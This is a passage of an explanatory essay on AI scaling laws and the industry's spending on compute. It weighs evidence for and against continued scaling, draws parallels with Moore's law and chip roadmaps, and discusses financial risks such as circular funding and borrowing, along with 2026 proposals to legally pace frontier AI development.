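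Hooker later argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has about 22 times as many parameters. The comparison exaggerates the point, because scaling laws depend on compute as well as size. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon saw 3.5 trillion. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so Falcon used only about five times as much. Better data and methods still made up that difference, but this means that models had improved for a given amount of compute, not that more compute had stopped helping. Hooker's stronger objection is that scaling laws reliably predict pre-training loss, but performance on particular tasks follows them much less closely.

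Some companies also benefit from belief in scaling laws. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argues that it is no accident that the industry "locked into this large-scale AI paradigm" while cloud companies dominated the AI labs. Companies that rent out data centers gain if the best method needs them, which gives these companies a motive to promote scale but does not make scaling laws wrong.

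The industry has not committed entirely to one method. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes large investments in other approaches, such as models that learn how the physical world behaves. Hooker co-founded Adaption Labs believing that scale is no longer enough, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had raised $50 million. Emergence Capital, one of its backers, says in *Adaptable AI for an Adapting World* that most AI founders it met in the past year had pitched scale-at-all-costs labs. Emergence had just invested in the opposite approach, so it had some reason to stress the contrast. But OpenAI's March funding round was more than 2,400 times as large as Adaption's.

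### In 2020 hardly anyone believed it

If belief in scaling had created the trend, the belief should have come first. Branwen's essay, written in 2020 before the spending boom, is a useful record of what people believed. Most people, including Branwen, had expected returns to diminish as models approached 100 billion parameters. Researchers showed little interest when OpenAI released GPT-3, and much of the public discussion was dismissive. GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, and many researchers thought it absurd to spend 100 times as much.

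Branwen thought GPT-3's results showed that skeptics of the scaling hypothesis were wrong, but expected them not to change their minds. Because the hypothesis was so unpopular, Branwen wrote, GPT-3 was unlikely to start an "arms race." The scaling curves continued as Branwen predicted, but a race did begin. By 2026, according to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, people often regarded scaling laws as obvious and almost trivial.

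The race to invest in AI became obvious only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and people began to pay for it. The company reached $1 billion in revenue within a year, and the supply of AI chips grew sixfold in 2023. This suggests that ChatGPT's commercial success did more than scaling laws to persuade most investors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues more generally that developers kept buying compute because earlier purchases had reliably improved their models.

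Training compute was already growing quickly before there were neural scaling laws, and it grew faster between 2012 and 2017 than it has since 2020. Similarly, components per chip doubled fastest before anyone planned around Moore's law. However, the belief that more compute and data would improve results is older than neural scaling laws. Varoquaux and colleagues quote the 2012 AlexNet paper's prediction that its results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets." A training run that cost a few million dollars also needed only a research manager's approval. Runs now cost about $500 million, and Bengio and colleagues cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Companies have to persuade outsiders to fund runs this expensive, so shared expectations matter more than they did in 2012.

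So far, AI revenue has grown fast enough to support the believers' optimism. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scores 18 months of AI forecasts, reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. That much customer spending suggests that the investment is not purely a bubble.

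A small group's belief can also matter. Any well-funded laboratory could have trained GPT-3 and reached the same loss. OpenAI paid for the run because some of its researchers expected it to work, and the result later convinced others who had not expected this. Without those researchers, somebody else would probably have found the same thing a few years later.

### What takes the place of a roadmap

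AI developers have nothing like the chipmakers' roadmaps of the 1990s. Lu describes Moore's law as a "coordination device" for the chip industry, whereas the parts of AI computing improve at different speeds.

Several things partly serve the purpose of an industry roadmap. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, publishes a release schedule. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed new chip generations through 2028 and explained that customers need to arrange land and power for their data centers two or three years ahead. But a single seller wrote this schedule and has an obvious interest in having buyers plan around its products.

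Developers also announce data centers long before they build them. Bengio and colleagues mention Meta's plan to spend $65 billion and OpenAI's plan to spend $500 billion. In September 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. OpenAI's $500 billion plan is for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate a gigawatt a week would cost $2.6 trillion a year. Such announcements give power companies and chipmakers a reason to expand, and a new chip factory takes three to five years to build. They also put pressure on rivals, who may conclude they have to match the plans.

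| What suppliers need to know | Chipmaking in the 1990s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the next generation arrives | Industry roadmap | Nvidia's release schedule |
| How much customers will buy | Forecasts and competitors' behavior | Announced data centers and long-term contracts |
| What each part must achieve | Published targets for size and cost | No shared targets |
| Who agreed to it | Hundreds of engineers from rival firms | Each company separately |

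A scaling law could supply some of the missing targets, because it gives the compute needed to reach a chosen loss. But it doesn't set a date for reaching that loss, and the leading companies no longer publish the constants for their own models.

The lack of a shared plan matters less to AI developers than it would have to chipmakers, because a laboratory can train a model on whatever chips it can get, without waiting for many suppliers to be ready at once. The suppliers carry more of the risk. Friar writes that OpenAI needs to make commitments years in advance, but that it structures its contracts for flexibility and commits capital in stages, "against real demand signals." A headline figure of $500 billion is therefore a weaker commitment than it sounds. A power company that builds for the full amount could be left with half the demand it expected, much as toolmakers invested in machines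 for larger wafers before chipmakers wanted them.

### How the loop could break

Disappointing models are one threat to the belief in scaling. In November 2024 The Information and Bloomberg reported that new models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved less than the companies had hoped. Sutskever, once the best-known champion of scaling, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that researchers were back in "the age of wonder and discovery." The Obsolete Newsletter quoted the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the scaling paradigm breaks down once models become expensive enough.

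Spending did not fall. The companies put more compute into post-training and into letting models work longer on each answer, which soon produced large gains. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl had argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare scaling dead, and GPT-4.5, released in February, performed about as well as earlier models had suggested it would. Still, "scaling" now referred to more than it had in 2020, much as Moore's law had shifted from describing the cheapest chip to describing the most complex one. The newer methods have much shorter records, and Lu notes that researchers have not agreed on an equation for them. Investors who trust these methods because pre-training followed a smooth curve for years are assuming that the newer methods will behave similarly.

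Cheaper AI could also break the loop if it reduced the need for chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivaled OpenAI's. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million in computing, excluding earlier research and experiments. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors seem to have reasoned that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer.

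Altman replied to that reasoning in the second point of *Three Observations*, published less than two weeks later. If the price of using AI falls tenfold, total spending still rises as long as people use it more than ten times as much. Varoquaux and colleagues call this the Jevons paradox and argue that, because of it, efficiency will not reduce AI's use of resources. Chip sales kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, so Altman was right on this occasion. The share price fell because beliefs about future demand changed in a day, before customers had cancelled many orders.

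Borrowing makes such a change more dangerous because lenders expect repayment on a fixed date, while shareholders can wait for profits. As Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the Bank of England warned in late November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

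OpenAI's March funding round is an example of circular funding. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank anchored the round, and OpenAI buys computing from both Amazon and Nvidia. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer, which spends $8 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $8 billion in sales, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. A graph of chip sales would look the same if the $8 billion had come from people using AI. Unlike Charles Ponzi, these companies sell a real product, so the test is how much of the spending outside customers eventually cover.

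At the March rate of $2 billion a month, OpenAI's revenue would cover about half of the roughly $50 billion it has committed to compute for 2026. Investors valued the company at $852 billion, about 35 times its annual revenue at that rate, which makes sense only if they expected rapid growth to continue. In May, Friar answered concerns that the company had missed internal targets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026). She said that it was beating its plan overall but was still a young business and "not perfectly forecastable."

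Bengio and colleagues write that if revenue fell short, companies might sharply cut spending. The fivefold annual growth in training compute would then slow, and progress would depend more on better algorithms. Pessimism could be self-fulfilling, because lenders who pulled out for fear of slower progress would help cause it. The history of bank runs suggests that the damage would be uneven. Sound banks usually survived, and a developer with strong revenue could probably find other lenders. But chips are poor collateral, because if performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, new chips will offer 3.3 times as much computing per dollar after three years.

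### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. The people who build the largest models evidently think that human decisions, rather than a natural process, set the pace.

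In November, Amodei gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposed law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading labs and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Even a short wait could noticeably change a time trend, though it would leave the scaling law unchanged. Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every six months. Adding two or three months to each cycle would cut the rate of progress by 25 to 33 percent, if the developer did nothing useful in the extra time. Going back from two-year to three-year chip generations would have had a similar effect.

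One can object that no company is free to make this choice. Flamm's treadmill applies to AI developers at least as well as to chipmakers, since a laboratory that slows down alone loses customers, researchers and investors to competitors that don't. OpenAI, for example, could choose how to compete but had much less choice about whether to. By Epoch's account, its decision to train GPT-5 with less compute was partly a response to Anthropic's lead in programming.

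On this view, the request for legislation makes sense, because companies that would each prefer a slower pace if their rivals also slowed down have good reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone. They might also want a rule that burdens smaller competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in December. Both motives could be present, but the waiting period would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models, so it is poorly suited to protecting them.

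A statute requiring AI companies to slow down would avoid the antitrust problems that an agreement among them might raise. It would bind every company within its jurisdiction, but not developers in countries without such a law. Chipmakers who wanted a slower cycle had no such rule to rely on.
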